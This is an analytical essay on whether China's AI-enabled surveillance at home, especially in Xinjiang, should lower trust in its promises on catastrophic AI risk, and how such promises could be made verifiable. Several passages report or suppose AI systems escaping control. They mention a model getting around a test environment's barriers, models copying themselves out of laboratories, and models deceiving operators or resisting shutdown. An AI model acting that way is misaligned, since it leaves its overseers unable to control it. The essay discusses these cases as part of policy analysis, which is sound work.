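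Defenders of the Chinese approach can also draw on *minben* (民本), the older idea that the people are the root of the state. The Book of Documents, one of the Confucian classics, describes the state as secure when this root is firm. In the fourth century BC, the philosopher Mencius ranked the people above the ruler and held that a tyrant lost his claim to the throne. Under *minben*, a ruler should feed and protect the people but need not give them a vote or a right to privacy. Still, the idea is more than an excuse for power, because Mencius would have judged a government by how it treated its subjects.

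The government's first white paper on human rights, published in 1991, called subsistence the most important human right, because the others mean nothing to people who cannot survive. Beijing later ranked development alongside it. As evidence of results, it can cite the World Bank's count that close to 800 million people in China escaped extreme poverty over four decades. On this view, rich countries that lecture China about privacy are ranking rights from their own position of comfort.

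Security comes next, because people cannot enjoy any right if they are killed in an attack. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, explains that the leadership sees no contradiction because it treats stability as a collective good that outranks individual privacy. The leadership can then use AI against people it regards as terrorists and still claim to protect the majority from harmful AI.

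Beijing applies this reasoning to Xinjiang. Separatist and religious violence had killed civilians there and elsewhere in China, and officials say early intervention stopped it. They object to foreign criticism partly because, they say, the UN Charter protects matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction.

People's Daily's *China promotes "tech for good" to safeguard human rights* (2026) gives more positive examples, including a school in Hangzhou for children with special needs. Over 13 years, the school has developed a system that combines data on each child's thinking, social skills and rehabilitation, which teachers use to plan that child's lessons. Foreign visitors on the same tour tried robotic exoskeletons for older and disabled people. Huang Jinrong, a human rights scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Xinhua that putting AI into schools and public services embodied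 the people-centred approach.

The visitors were on an official tour, and the article gives no figures on how much the children benefited. But there is no reason to doubt that AI helps some of them, or that many Chinese officials think first of such uses when they hear "people-centred". Like the police, the school combines records to profile individuals, but it does so to help the child, while a police profile may prevent someone from taking a train or lead to the loss of a job.

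### Where the defence runs out

The security argument is strongest for measures that clearly prevent violence, and it weakens as the link to violence becomes less direct. Few people anywhere object to cameras in a railway station, or to police searching the footage for someone who has stabbed passengers. To justify detaining a woman because she once spent a night in Hotan, the Chinese government would have to show that detaining such people prevents attacks, and it has published no such evidence.

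Beijing's own figures weaken its argument. A 2019 white paper reported that the authorities in Xinjiang had arrested 12,995 terrorists since 2014. According to the leaked police bulletin, officials in southern Xinjiang sent more people than that to the camps in one week of 2017. Even if every arrest was justified, the camps must have held many people whom the police did not regard as terrorists. Beijing might answer that it was preventing people from becoming terrorists, but that reasoning could justify detaining someone for almost any habit.

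Ranking subsistence ahead of other rights does little to remove the contradiction either, because China can feed Uyghurs without recording their prayers in a database. The case is different from that of a country short of food, which may have to choose between spending on grain and spending on courts.

Non-interference is a serious principle for countries that foreign powers once invaded or colonised. But China publishes a yearly report on human rights violations in the United States, so it evidently accepts that governments may criticise one another. The principle is a better argument against sanctions or force than against criticism.

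### Do Western governments do the same?

Beijing also accuses its critics of double standards, and it has good evidence. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. An official oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. After the attacks of September 2001, New York's police sent plain-clothes officers to map Muslim neighbourhoods and listen in cafés and mosques. The commander in charge testified in 2012 that the work had produced no leads during his time there.

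Britain intercepted communications in bulk, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that its system had violated the right to privacy. Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026) reports that British police have since bought face-recognition equipment that Israeli intelligence used on Palestinians in Gaza, and that US agencies have used AI to find and arrest undocumented immigrants. Britain was among the countries that approved UNESCO's clause on mass surveillance.

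China has never ratified the UN covenant on civil and political rights, which protects privacy, while the United States has never ratified its counterpart on economic and social rights, which protects food, housing and health care.

So governments that criticise China have spied on whole populations, singled out a religious minority and exaggerated the benefits. The main difference is that people in those countries could challenge the surveillance. A US appeals court ruled in 2015 that the phone records programme was unlawful, and Congress ended it a month later. New York's police disbanded the unit that mapped Muslim neighbourhoods after journalists exposed it. In 2020 Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, won a ruling that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watch list. It seems very unlikely that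 a Chinese court would rule that police have too much freedom to decide who counts as a key person.

These remedies were slow and incomplete. The phone programme ran for years in secret, the European ruling allowed bulk interception to continue with better safeguards, and British police expanded face recognition despite Bridges's victory. US courts offer little protection to foreigners, including Chinese citizens, whose messages American agencies intercept abroad. Still, none of these programmes led to the mass detention of a minority, and critics could campaign against them without losing the right to speak.

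A double standard would discredit some of China's accusers, but it would not show that China has kept its promises, because two governments can break the same promise.

### What do the texts China accepts require?

Beijing often objects that critics are imposing Western values, so the fairest test is a text that Beijing itself endorses. In a 2018 letter, Xi praised the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a document of great significance in the history of human civilisation, and called a happy life for the people the greatest human right. A Chinese diplomat, P. C. Chang, played a leading part in drafting the Declaration, although he represented the Nationalist government that the Communists drove from the mainland in 1949.

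Parts of the Declaration support Beijing. Article 25 recognises a right to food, housing and medical care, and the text does not rank free speech above that right. Article 29 recognises duties to the community and allows governments to limit rights for public order and the general welfare.

But the Declaration gives its rights to "everyone". Article 12 forbids arbitrary interference with a person's privacy, Article 9 forbids arbitrary detention, and Article 2 rules out distinctions by race or religion. Article 29 also requires any limit on rights to be "determined by law". A secret rule in police software that treats avoiding the front door as suspicious could hardly meet that condition, since people can't obey a rule they aren't allowed to read.

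Unlike the Declaration, the convention against racial discrimination is a treaty, and China has been a party to it since 1981. It defines discrimination by "purpose or effect", so Beijing could not defend the IJOP merely by showing that most of its rules did not mention Uyghurs.

China gives special importance to the UN's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development, and marked its fortieth anniversary at a forum in Beijing in June 2026. Article 2 makes "the human person" the central subject of development. In 1993 China also joined the consensus behind the Vienna Declaration, under which a country may not use a lack of development to justify curtailing human rights. The Vienna Declaration recognizes that national and regional differences matter, but gives every state a duty to protect all human rights, whatever its political system.

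The collective reading is therefore a real tradition with some support in international texts, but China has repeatedly endorsed documents that reject it as a complete account of human rights. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) argues that Beijing is trying to change those standards by filling new AI agreements with references to sovereignty and development. Wang is a critic of the Chinese government, and many developing countries have their own reasons to want such language. Whether or not Wang is right about Beijing's aim, the earlier documents remain in place.

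### Do Chinese people support surveillance?

If "the people" are the judge, their opinion matters, and many seem to approve. *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (Kostka, 2019) surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users about systems that reward or punish people for their conduct, and 80% approved. *Between Security and Convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) found that internet users in China accepted face recognition more readily than those in the United States, Britain or Germany.

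Yet MERICS cites a 2019 survey in which more than 70% of respondents worried about their privacy as face recognition spread. The findings are compatible, since someone may fear that a property company will leak their face data and still want cameras that catch burglars. DigiChina also observed that many Chinese citizens seemed less troubled by the government collecting data than by companies doing so.

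Approval also depends on what people know. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, told some students that the authorities could use these systems for political repression. Those students supported the systems less than the others did. Since censors limit news of such uses, ordinary surveys probably overstate how much an informed public would support the systems.

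Others may know but be afraid to answer honestly. Researchers can get round this with a list experiment. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to admit to agreeing with the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with an average of 2.0 statements and the second with 2.6, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

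Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* More than 90% of respondents supported the Party when asked directly, compared with between 50% and 70% in the list experiments. Even the lower figure may be too high, because some people might not trust the method. The experiments measured support for the Party rather than for surveillance, so readers cannot simply subtract 20 or 40 points from Kostka's results. But people who worry that the police are watching them have an obvious reason to be careful when a stranger asks about surveillance.

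Most people in China may well support street cameras, but that would be weak evidence about views in Xinjiang. Uyghurs make up less than 1% of China's population, so a national survey could find 90% approval even if every Uyghur objected.

### Three kinds of gap

A government's conduct can differ from its words because it does not believe them, because it uses them in another sense, or because its officials disobey a policy that its leaders sincerely want. People who call China hypocritical usually mean the first.

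These explanations would leave different evidence. If officials are disobeying, we would expect the leadership to correct them once it finds out. If the government is using a word in its own sense, it will tend to use it the same way at home and defend its conduct openly. If it never meant the promise, it is more likely to conceal what it does or make no effort to turn the promise into rules.

Disobedience by officials is consistent with the red health codes in Zhengzhou and the local rules on searching drivers' phones, since higher authorities stepped in. It may also explain some leaks and sales of police data. It does not explain the IJOP, because the officials who ran it were doing what their superiors wanted.

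The apparent contradiction over "people-centred" arises mostly because Beijing and foreign governments understand the phrase differently. Beijing uses it at home as well as abroad, and has explained for decades that it puts collective welfare and stability first. The same goes for "human control". Foreign governments that took these phrases as promises to respect individual privacy could have known that Beijing meant something else.

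The UNESCO clause is harder to explain in this way. China had an obvious opportunity to put the clause's ban into effect when it wrote detailed rules on cameras and face recognition in 2025, but the rules don't include it. Beijing may have read the clause narrowly, or its diplomats may have approved a voluntary text without asking the police, but more likely nobody in authority ever intended to apply the clause to the police.

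The charge that China adopted its 2023 clause against ethnic bias in AI in bad faith is plausible, because the state later spent money on language models to monitor minorities. But the charge remains unproven without proof that police kept using ethnicity alarms after 2023.

The best evidence of insincerity concerns the camps. The Chinese embassy claimed that people in them were free, but the leaked manual describes locked dormitories, and no theory of collective rights can reconcile the two. Nor does the doctrine explain why Beijing tried to keep the camps secret if it believed they served the people.

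## Is surveillance at home a reason to doubt China's promises on catastrophic AI risk?

China's conduct at home gives foreign governments some reason to doubt its promises on catastrophic AI risk, though for several of those promises the reason is weaker than critics suppose. Doubt is most justified when keeping a promise would require officials to admit something embarrassing, because Beijing hid the Xinjiang camps for as long as it could. Governments have the least reason to doubt promises that the Party would hurt itself by breaking. For example, an AI system that nobody could switch off would threaten China's leaders along with everyone else.

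### Why critics expect a broken promise

The simplest argument for doubt is that a government that breaks its word on rights will also break it on safety. China approved a clause against using AI for mass surveillance in 2021, but included no such clause in its detailed 2025 rules on surveillance cameras and facial recognition. Critics expect it to treat a promise about dangerous AI the same way.

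Treating surveillance at home as a reason to doubt China's promises on catastrophic AI risk assumes that honesty is a general trait, which is doubtful even for people. Many people cheat on their taxes but pay their gambling debts. Governments are even less consistent, because different ministries handle different promises and the penalties for breaking them vary.

A better argument is that no Chinese court, newspaper or opposition party could stop the police from building the IJOP, and none could stop the leadership from abandoning a limit on dangerous AI models. An American engineer who knew that a laboratory was secretly breaking such a limit could tell a journalist or a member of Congress, at some risk to their career, while a Chinese engineer who disclosed a secret breach could go to prison for leaking state secrets. On this view, the personal honesty of Chinese leaders hardly matters,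 and other governments should discount their promises because the leaders are able to break them quietly.

Concealment matters most for the incident channel the two governments agreed on in September, because it is useful only if each side reports its own accidents. The Chinese embassy in London called the leaked camp documents fabrications, although specialists judged them authentic. Officials who denied the camps might also deny that a Chinese model had copied itself out of a laboratory.

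The leadership might not even know about the accident. When officials in Xinjiang had too many IJOP alerts to investigate, some cleared the alerts by entering harmless answers. An AI developer that expected to fail a safety test would be similarly tempted, and so would a local government that had invested in it.

### Does "AI safety" mean the Party's safety?

A sincere promise about AI safety can still mislead if the two sides mean different things by "safety". Ryan and colleagues argue that "AI safety" in China is a system of political control, in which AI must serve "core socialist values" and the stability of the state. The government has made AI safety part of the Comprehensive National Security Concept, a doctrine that treats political, economic, technological and social dangers as one security problem.

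Their best evidence is a national standard from 2025 for chatbots and other generative AI. Developers must reject any source of training data if more than 5% of it is "illegal or undesirable information". They must also check by hand at least 4,000 items from each body of training data, and at least 96% must pass. They also need at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Other regulations define much of what counts as illegal, including content that "subverts state power" or "harms the national image".

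Tests like these measure what a model will say, not whether it would deceive its operators or resist being switched off, so a developer could comply fully and still release a model that nobody could control. SCSP also finds that Chinese companies worry more about breaking rules on political content, which could soon ruin their business, than about a catastrophe that may never happen.

But "AI safety" in China covers more than politics. The standard's 31 risks also include discrimination and violations of privacy. A 2025 report on AI *anquan* by CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, used its safety benchmark to measure how often models make things up, which an American engineer would also recognise as a question of technical reliability. All fifteen models did so more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*,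 a partial translation.

The American meaning of AI safety has changed too. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that President Biden's policy tied AI safety to testing and civil rights, whereas the second Trump administration dropped the civil rights protections and asked for AI free from "ideological bias". It also removed the word "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute. The ASPI study concedes that algorithms in democracies have led to racial profiling and wrongful debt collection, but holds that the crucial difference is intent, because democracies cause such harm through neglect while China causes it by design. Intent matters a great deal in deciding who deserves blame, but a negotiator has the narrower problem of finding out which dangers the other side will act on.

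Careful drafting could remove much of the ambiguity. Two governments could promise to report any model that copies itself onto computers its developer does not control, instead of promising "safe" AI. An engineer in either country could tell whether that had happened, and neither government could fulfil the promise by censoring political content.

### Why a repressive government might keep its word

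States often keep security agreements because the agreements benefit them, regardless of how they treat their own citizens. The Soviet Union imprisoned dissidents while observing some limits on its missiles, though it also broke its promise not to make biological weapons. The United States, unlike the Uyghurs, can punish Beijing for breaking its word, for example by restricting its access to advanced chips.

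Surveillance may even suggest that the Party would take the danger of uncontrollable AI seriously. In one case, police visit a 74-year-old petitioner whenever he turns off his phone. A leadership that wants that much control over one elderly man is unlikely to be complacent about software that pursues its own aims. If so, the desire for control that makes critics distrust the Party also gives it a motive to keep a promise about uncontrollable AI.

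However, a government that wants to keep control of AI may not know how. Officials who fear dangerous AI could respond with more censorship and registration, since those are the tools they know, but training a model to give orthodox answers about history does not make it obedient in other ways.

Rivalry with the United States is a bigger reason to doubt China's promises. A country that secretly breaks a shared limit keeps all the advantage of the stronger model, while everyone shares the risk of disaster. Chinese leaders could therefore sincerely fear losing control of AI and still decide that falling behind the United States would be worse. American leaders face the same temptation. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

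Sceptics also point to China's motives. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, an article in ASPI's The Strategist, calls Beijing's AI diplomacy largely self-serving. It cites Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who says China wants foreign models, talent, chips and research because it still needs them. Self-interest can make a promise more credible, but only if the benefit comes from keeping it. If China talks about safety mainly to get chips, it may lose interest in safety once it has them or gives up hope of getting them.

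### How much should trust fall?

To see what the two sides are arguing about, suppose 200 governments promise to limit dangerous AI and only half will keep the promise. An outsider who knows nothing else should put the chance that any one of them keeps its word at 50%.

Suppose that 90 of the 100 breakers and 80 of the 100 keepers say one thing about human rights and do another. Of the 170 governments with this gap, 80 keep their word, so an outsider who notices the gap should lower their trust only slightly, from 50% to 47%. If only 30 of the keepers show the gap, then 30 of 120 such governments keep their word, and trust should fall to 25%.

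| | Gap does little harm to trust | Gap does great harm to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Promise-breakers that show the gap | 90% | 90% |
| Promise-keepers that show the gap | 80% | 30% |
| Trust before seeing the gap | 50% | 50% |
| Trust after seeing the gap | 47% | 25% |

The figure for promise-breakers is the same in both columns, so the dispute is over the figure for promise-keepers, which is how often governments that honour security agreements also fail to practise what they preach about rights. Critics of China usually argue as if this were rare. People who want to keep the two issues apart think it is common, and they can point to American and British bulk surveillance and to the several governments that approved UNESCO's clause while already using AI for mass surveillance.

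The answer depends partly on how one describes the gap between China's words and its conduct. Many governments endorse privacy and spy on their citizens anyway, but very few have sent hundreds of thousands of people to camps and denied it. The narrower description fits fewer of the governments that keep security agreements, but it also fits fewer of those that break them, since most of those have never run such camps. If 10% of breakers and 5% of keepers had done something comparable, trust that China will keep its promises would fall from 50% to 33%. This is a larger fall than in the mildest case, but its size depends on the ratio between the two percentages, not on how cruel or unusual the conduct was in itself.

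Critics can also go wrong by counting the same fact several times. The Police Cloud, the scoring of petitioners and the IJOP probably all exist because the Party ranks political stability above individual privacy. Someone who lowered their trust separately for each programme would soon be almost certain that China would break its promises, but once an outsider knows the Party's priorities, another camera network gives them little further reason for distrust.

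A negotiator's initial confidence matters as much as the evidence. If a negotiator starts out 80% confident that China will keep an agreement, because it serves China's interests and others could detect a breach, that confidence falls only to 57% even in the harsher case, where 90% of breakers and 30% of keepers show gaps. A negotiator who knew nothing about China's interests would have little reason to start that high.

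### What have Chinese leaders said about losing control?

Chinese officials were writing about loss of control well before Xi mentioned it. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces the idea to a September 2024 safety framework produced under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Its drafters could not rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. A year later they added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked the new version with dangers to human survival.

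The third version came out in September 2026. Its drafters warn of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). In May, the regulator and other agencies had issued guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The agencies list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. These guidelines are better evidence than a speech to foreign guests because they ask Chinese companies to act.

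Xi addressed the subject later. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he called for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). In January 2026 he warned the Politburo about losing control of new technologies in general. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on his Shanghai speech that July, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS says the speech contains his first known reference to losing control of AI in particular.

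Arcesati doubts that we can tell from this reference what Xi fears. Western researchers worry mostly about alignment, meaning whether an AI system's goals match what its makers intended, and Arcesati finds no clear sign that China's leaders share that worry. However, Xi distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones. Inherent risks presumably come from the technology itself, so he may have had flawed models in mind as well as people who misuse them.

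Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, notes that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of a speech, but Xi gave it a prominent place in Shanghai and had discussed it at length at a science conference a few days before. Lu suggests that officials saw little urgency while Chinese models lagged, and more as the models approached the frontier. Officials also want foreign customers and governments to regard China as responsible. Lu cannot tell whether the change is strategic or merely opportunistic.

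If officials worry more as Chinese models improve, they should be more worried now than in July, because in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. If instead they mainly want a good reputation, they will prefer statements to restrictions that cost Chinese companies business.

### The minister's list

The best evidence that Beijing has other priorities is the September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who began with political security. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he then listed cyberattacks, foreign spying, leaks of sensitive data, restrictions on China's access to technology, laws that lag behind the technology, and changes in warfare. This summary does not include AI systems acting against their makers' intentions. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks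 different from China* (2026) notes that Chen did not mention human extinction either.

When Chen did discuss the most capable models, according to Reuters, he named two American ones, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He also accused foreign intelligence agencies of using AI to profile people and collect Chinese citizens' private data. The complaint is reasonable, but the minister's own government profiles petitioners.

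*La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026), which introduces a French translation of Chen's essay, observes that the Party fears losing political control above all. Chen's list supports this, but it is weaker evidence about the leadership as a whole, because a minister of state security is responsible for political security and would probably put it first in an essay on almost any subject.

Chen's remedies are more informative because they show what he would do with more authority. He wanted better monitoring, more home-grown technology, stricter security reviews and new laws. Some of these measures could help against a runaway model. But he also treated AI as a contest between major powers and, in a passage translated by Cowhig (2026) in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, called for using the state's power to mobilise resources across the country. These views give little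 reason to expect China to hold back its best models.

### What did Beijing reject when it rejected "fearmongering"?

The foreign ministry's complaint about fearmongering does not prove that Beijing dismisses the danger. Guo Jiakun, the spokesperson, was answering a question about Dario Amodei's essay, which also called a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger" and urged continued limits on chip sales. Global Times, a state newspaper, also objected to those positions, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". Guo added that all parties should work together on AI.

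A few days earlier, the same newspaper had reported a much more frightening claim without objecting to it. Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) translates the report, which said three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity before the end of this decade. Chinese censors evidently do not treat the subject as taboo, and People's Daily had discussed superintelligence with the safety researcher Zeng Yi in January.

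So the ministry's remark is better evidence of Beijing's view on chip controls than of its view on AI risk. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's difficulty to the Associated Press by asking what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to computing power. But Guo could have rejected the chip controls while welcoming a slowdown on equal terms. He did not, and no Chinese leader appears to have done so since.

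### The warning in Qiushi

The strongest official language came in November in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, whose readers include the officials who carry out policy. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay signed Qing Yuan, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from human expectations and could even threaten human survival.

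This is very close to what Western safety researchers mean by an alignment failure, and it goes further than anything Arcesati had found in July. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Qiushi's website repeated the passage word for word on 27 November, so the editors, at least, still stood by it.

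Qing Yuan's proposals are much milder than the essay's passage about human survival might suggest. The essay calls for safety red lines and emergency response systems, and repeats Xi's demand that AI remain under human control. But it asks for room for industry to experiment, opposes a single model of regulation and does not call for a slowdown. For countries that distrust one another, Qing Yuan suggests starting with less sensitive areas such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Qing Yuan argues that success on easy projects would build trust for harder ones, and that rivalry has already stalled work on military AI and joint risk assessment.

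Qing Yuan's essay contrasts Western countries, which start from the individual, with developing countries, which balance the individual against the public interest. Qing Yuan says this difference makes it hard to agree on limits for autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the use of data, but does not list loss of control over AI as an example. The omission may be accidental, but it is consistent with the idea that governments with very different views of privacy could still agree about AI that none of them can control.

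### Words that have cost little so far

Beijing gave up nothing by making any of these statements, so restrictions on Chinese companies would be more convincing. Chinese developers release many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and modify, and nobody can recall a dangerous model after people have copied it. Yet Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open source in July. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that the popularity of these models gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. She also expects stricter testing before release.

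Media reports before and after the speech suggested that Beijing might restrict foreign access to some models. Arcesati warns that this could have nothing to do with safety, since officials also want to stop Chinese know-how from leaking abroad. Outsiders could judge the motive by checking whether the rule also restricts dangerous models inside China, as a rule meant to prevent disaster would.

Chinese laboratories' plans are less reassuring than the official warnings. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments, safety pledges that AI developers made in 2024. It now wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, who also reports that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". American laboratories have similar ambitions. But Beijing's framework warns of self-accelerating AI,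 so what the authorities let Zhipu do next will be better evidence of whether they fear it than another speech. It will also be a more relevant test of China's promises on AI safety than police surveillance is, because it concerns a risk those promises cover.

### Whose control is "human control"?

The phrase has several possible meanings, and they put different people in control. In the May guidelines on AI agents, the human is the user, who should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In the safety frameworks, it is humanity, which might have to compete with AI for power. For the officials who regulate chatbots, control often means the Party's control over what people read. Arcesati adds that the Chinese word for "controllable" can also refer to cybersecurity or to a preference for domestic technology. Another essay in Qiushi, published the day before Xi's speech, used human control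 more broadly still, to include preserving people's own judgement in an age of AI.

These differences hardly matter for some dangers. If a model copies itself across the internet and resists deletion, the user, the developer, the Party and humanity have all lost control of it, and all of them would want to regain control. A Chinese promise to prevent this would be useful to Americans even if Xi cared only about the Party.

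The meanings of "human control" differ when AI does exactly what a government tells it to do. A future system that drafted arrest orders for likely dissidents and never disobeyed the police would be under human control in the Party's sense. A foreign government that had signed a statement on human control would have no grounds to complain, because the phrase doesn't require the humans in charge to answer to anyone.

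### Which promises does the Party have reason to keep?

The Party's interests match those of other governments on some AI risks and conflict with them on others, so "Can we trust China on AI?" is too broad a question.

| Possible promise | Would the Party gain by keeping it? | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its own advanced models under control | Yes | Fear of falling behind the United States |
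| Stop AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons | Yes | Open-weight models win users abroad |
| Report dangerous accidents quickly | Sometimes | Embarrassment, and officials who hide bad news |
| Limit AI in the armed forces | Sometimes | The army wants more of it |
| Slow down the most advanced models | Only if the United States does too | China wants to catch up |
| Refrain from using AI to entrench its own power | No | The Party benefits directly |

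The first two are the most promising subjects for an agreement. A pandemic that terrorists started with AI's help would kill Chinese people too, and a government worried about unrest has good reason to fear one. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, has suggested that China and the United States set common limits on loss of control and malicious use, starting with ways to detect and respond to incidents. He told The Paper (*米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, 2026) that without such cooperation the race to superintelligence would be hard to govern. Miailhe was in China to speak at a conference on global governance, so his praise for Beijing's safety framework was perhaps to be expected, but his proposal does not depend on it.

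The record in Xinjiang should lower trust most in China's promises to report AI accidents. The Party would want to hear about a dangerous American model at once, which gives it a reason to keep a reporting channel open. But it would be less eager to tell Washington that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of a model, especially if the Chinese public did not know. A partial remedy would be to define what counts as an accident and require companies to report one to both governments automatically, before any official decides whether the news is embarrassing.

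The evidence on China's military promises is mixed. A Chinese diplomat urged caution over military AI at the UN in September, and Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major operations. But SCSP finds little sign of support for restraint in the Chinese army's published doctrine, and in 2019 China made it a formal goal to use AI and other intelligent systems across its forces. An accidental war would be a disaster for the Party, but restraint could slow the army, and the Party might have to live with that disadvantage every day.

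The last promise in the table differs from the others because China's conduct at home is direct evidence about it. Some people who study catastrophic AI risk include the possibility that a small group could use obedient AI to rule indefinitely, because such rule might be as hard to reverse as a loss of control over AI. China's police already use AI to find protesters and discourage them from trying again. China has not promised to refrain from this, and neither government mentioned it in the September agreement.

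## Have repressive governments kept security agreements?

Repressive governments have kept some security agreements and broken others, and the Soviet Union did both at the same time. Their record on human rights treaties is poor, partly because other countries lose little when a repressive government breaks one. A better guide to whether Beijing would keep a promise to Washington is how governments like China's have acted when a rival could detect a violation and retaliate.

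### Why sign a treaty and ignore it?

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, compared 166 countries over nearly forty years, using ratings for genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's place in politics. Countries that had ratified human rights treaties generally had better ratings than those that had not. But rich, peaceful democracies tend to treat people better whether or not they sign anything, so she adjusted for wealth, war, democracy and each country's rating the year before. After this adjustment, she found that no treaty was reliably associated with better behaviour and that several appeared to be associated with worse behaviour.

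The evidence that countries behave worse after ratifying treaties is shaky. Hathaway found that ratifying the genocide convention was associated with worse ratings only when she controlled for lasting differences between countries, while ratifying the torture convention was associated with worse ratings only when she didn't. She also warned that the treaties may not be causing the abuse. Abusive governments may be more eager to sign, or outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have signed.

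In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui studied 153 countries from 1976 to 1999. They scored political murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment on a five-point scale, using reports from the US State Department and Amnesty International. Governments that had ratified more of the six main UN human rights treaties tended to repress their people more than otherwise similar governments. When they tested each treaty separately, the pattern held clearly for five. The link was too weak to rule out chance for the convention against racial discrimination, the treaty most relevant to Xinjiang.

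They also found that countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations repressed people less, perhaps because activists can hold a government to a promise it never meant to keep. This offers less hope in China, where a 2017 law requires foreign non-governmental organisations to register with the police.

Governments can ignore these treaties because other states have little incentive to enforce them. As Hathaway points out, a government's treatment of its own citizens does not directly harm other states. The United States can respond to a broken trade agreement by raising tariffs on Chinese goods, but it would gain nothing by torturing a prisoner because Chinese police had tortured one. A government that signs also gets credit for its stated position, which may reduce the pressure on it to change.

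*Political Institutions and Human Rights* (Vreeland 2008) found that dictatorships that torture are more likely to join the UN Convention against Torture than dictatorships that do not. By one measure, no dictatorship free of torture ratified the convention between 1985 and 1996, while those where torture was frequent ratified it at a rate of 5.8% a year.

Vreeland attributes this to whether a dictator allows more than one political party. Where a single party rules by fear, few people dare to oppose it, so the police torture fewer people. Where the ruler tolerates some opposition, people misjudge the limits and more of them are tortured. He estimates that among dictatorships with little torture in a given year, about 14% of those with several parties turn to high levels the next year, compared with 7% of the others. The legal parties also press the ruler for concessions, and joining the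 convention is an easy one to make. Of 122 dictatorships, 38 had ratified it by 1996, but only five had agreed to let a UN committee hear complaints from both foreign governments and individuals.

This explanation does not fit China well. The Communist Party tolerates no opposition party, yet Hathaway lists China among the countries that ratified the convention and went on abusing their citizens. China also refused to let the committee investigate suspected systematic torture. Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011), in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, offer another explanation, that a ruler who signs and then tortures anyway shows opponents how far he will go to stay in power. They find that authoritarian governments that signed lasted longer and faced less opposition at home.

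Whichever explanation is right, outsiders can learn very little about a government from its signature on a human rights treaty. Governments with terrible records ratify about as often as governments with good ones, according to *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, by Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer. A negotiator who wants a signature to show sincerity has to make signing more burdensome for an insincere government than for a sincere one.

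### Do governments promise only what they already planned?

A treaty can also have a perfect compliance record without changing what its members do. Suppose ten countries discuss a limit of 100 missiles each, and seven of them already have fewer and don't want more. If only those seven sign, every signatory complies, but the treaty doesn't remove any missiles.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, looked for this selection problem in an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule called Article VIII. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for foreign trade and similar transactions. Her data covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Among those that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signing. Most of the improvement therefore came before the promise, and she concluded that the promise itself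 had little power to restrain anyone.

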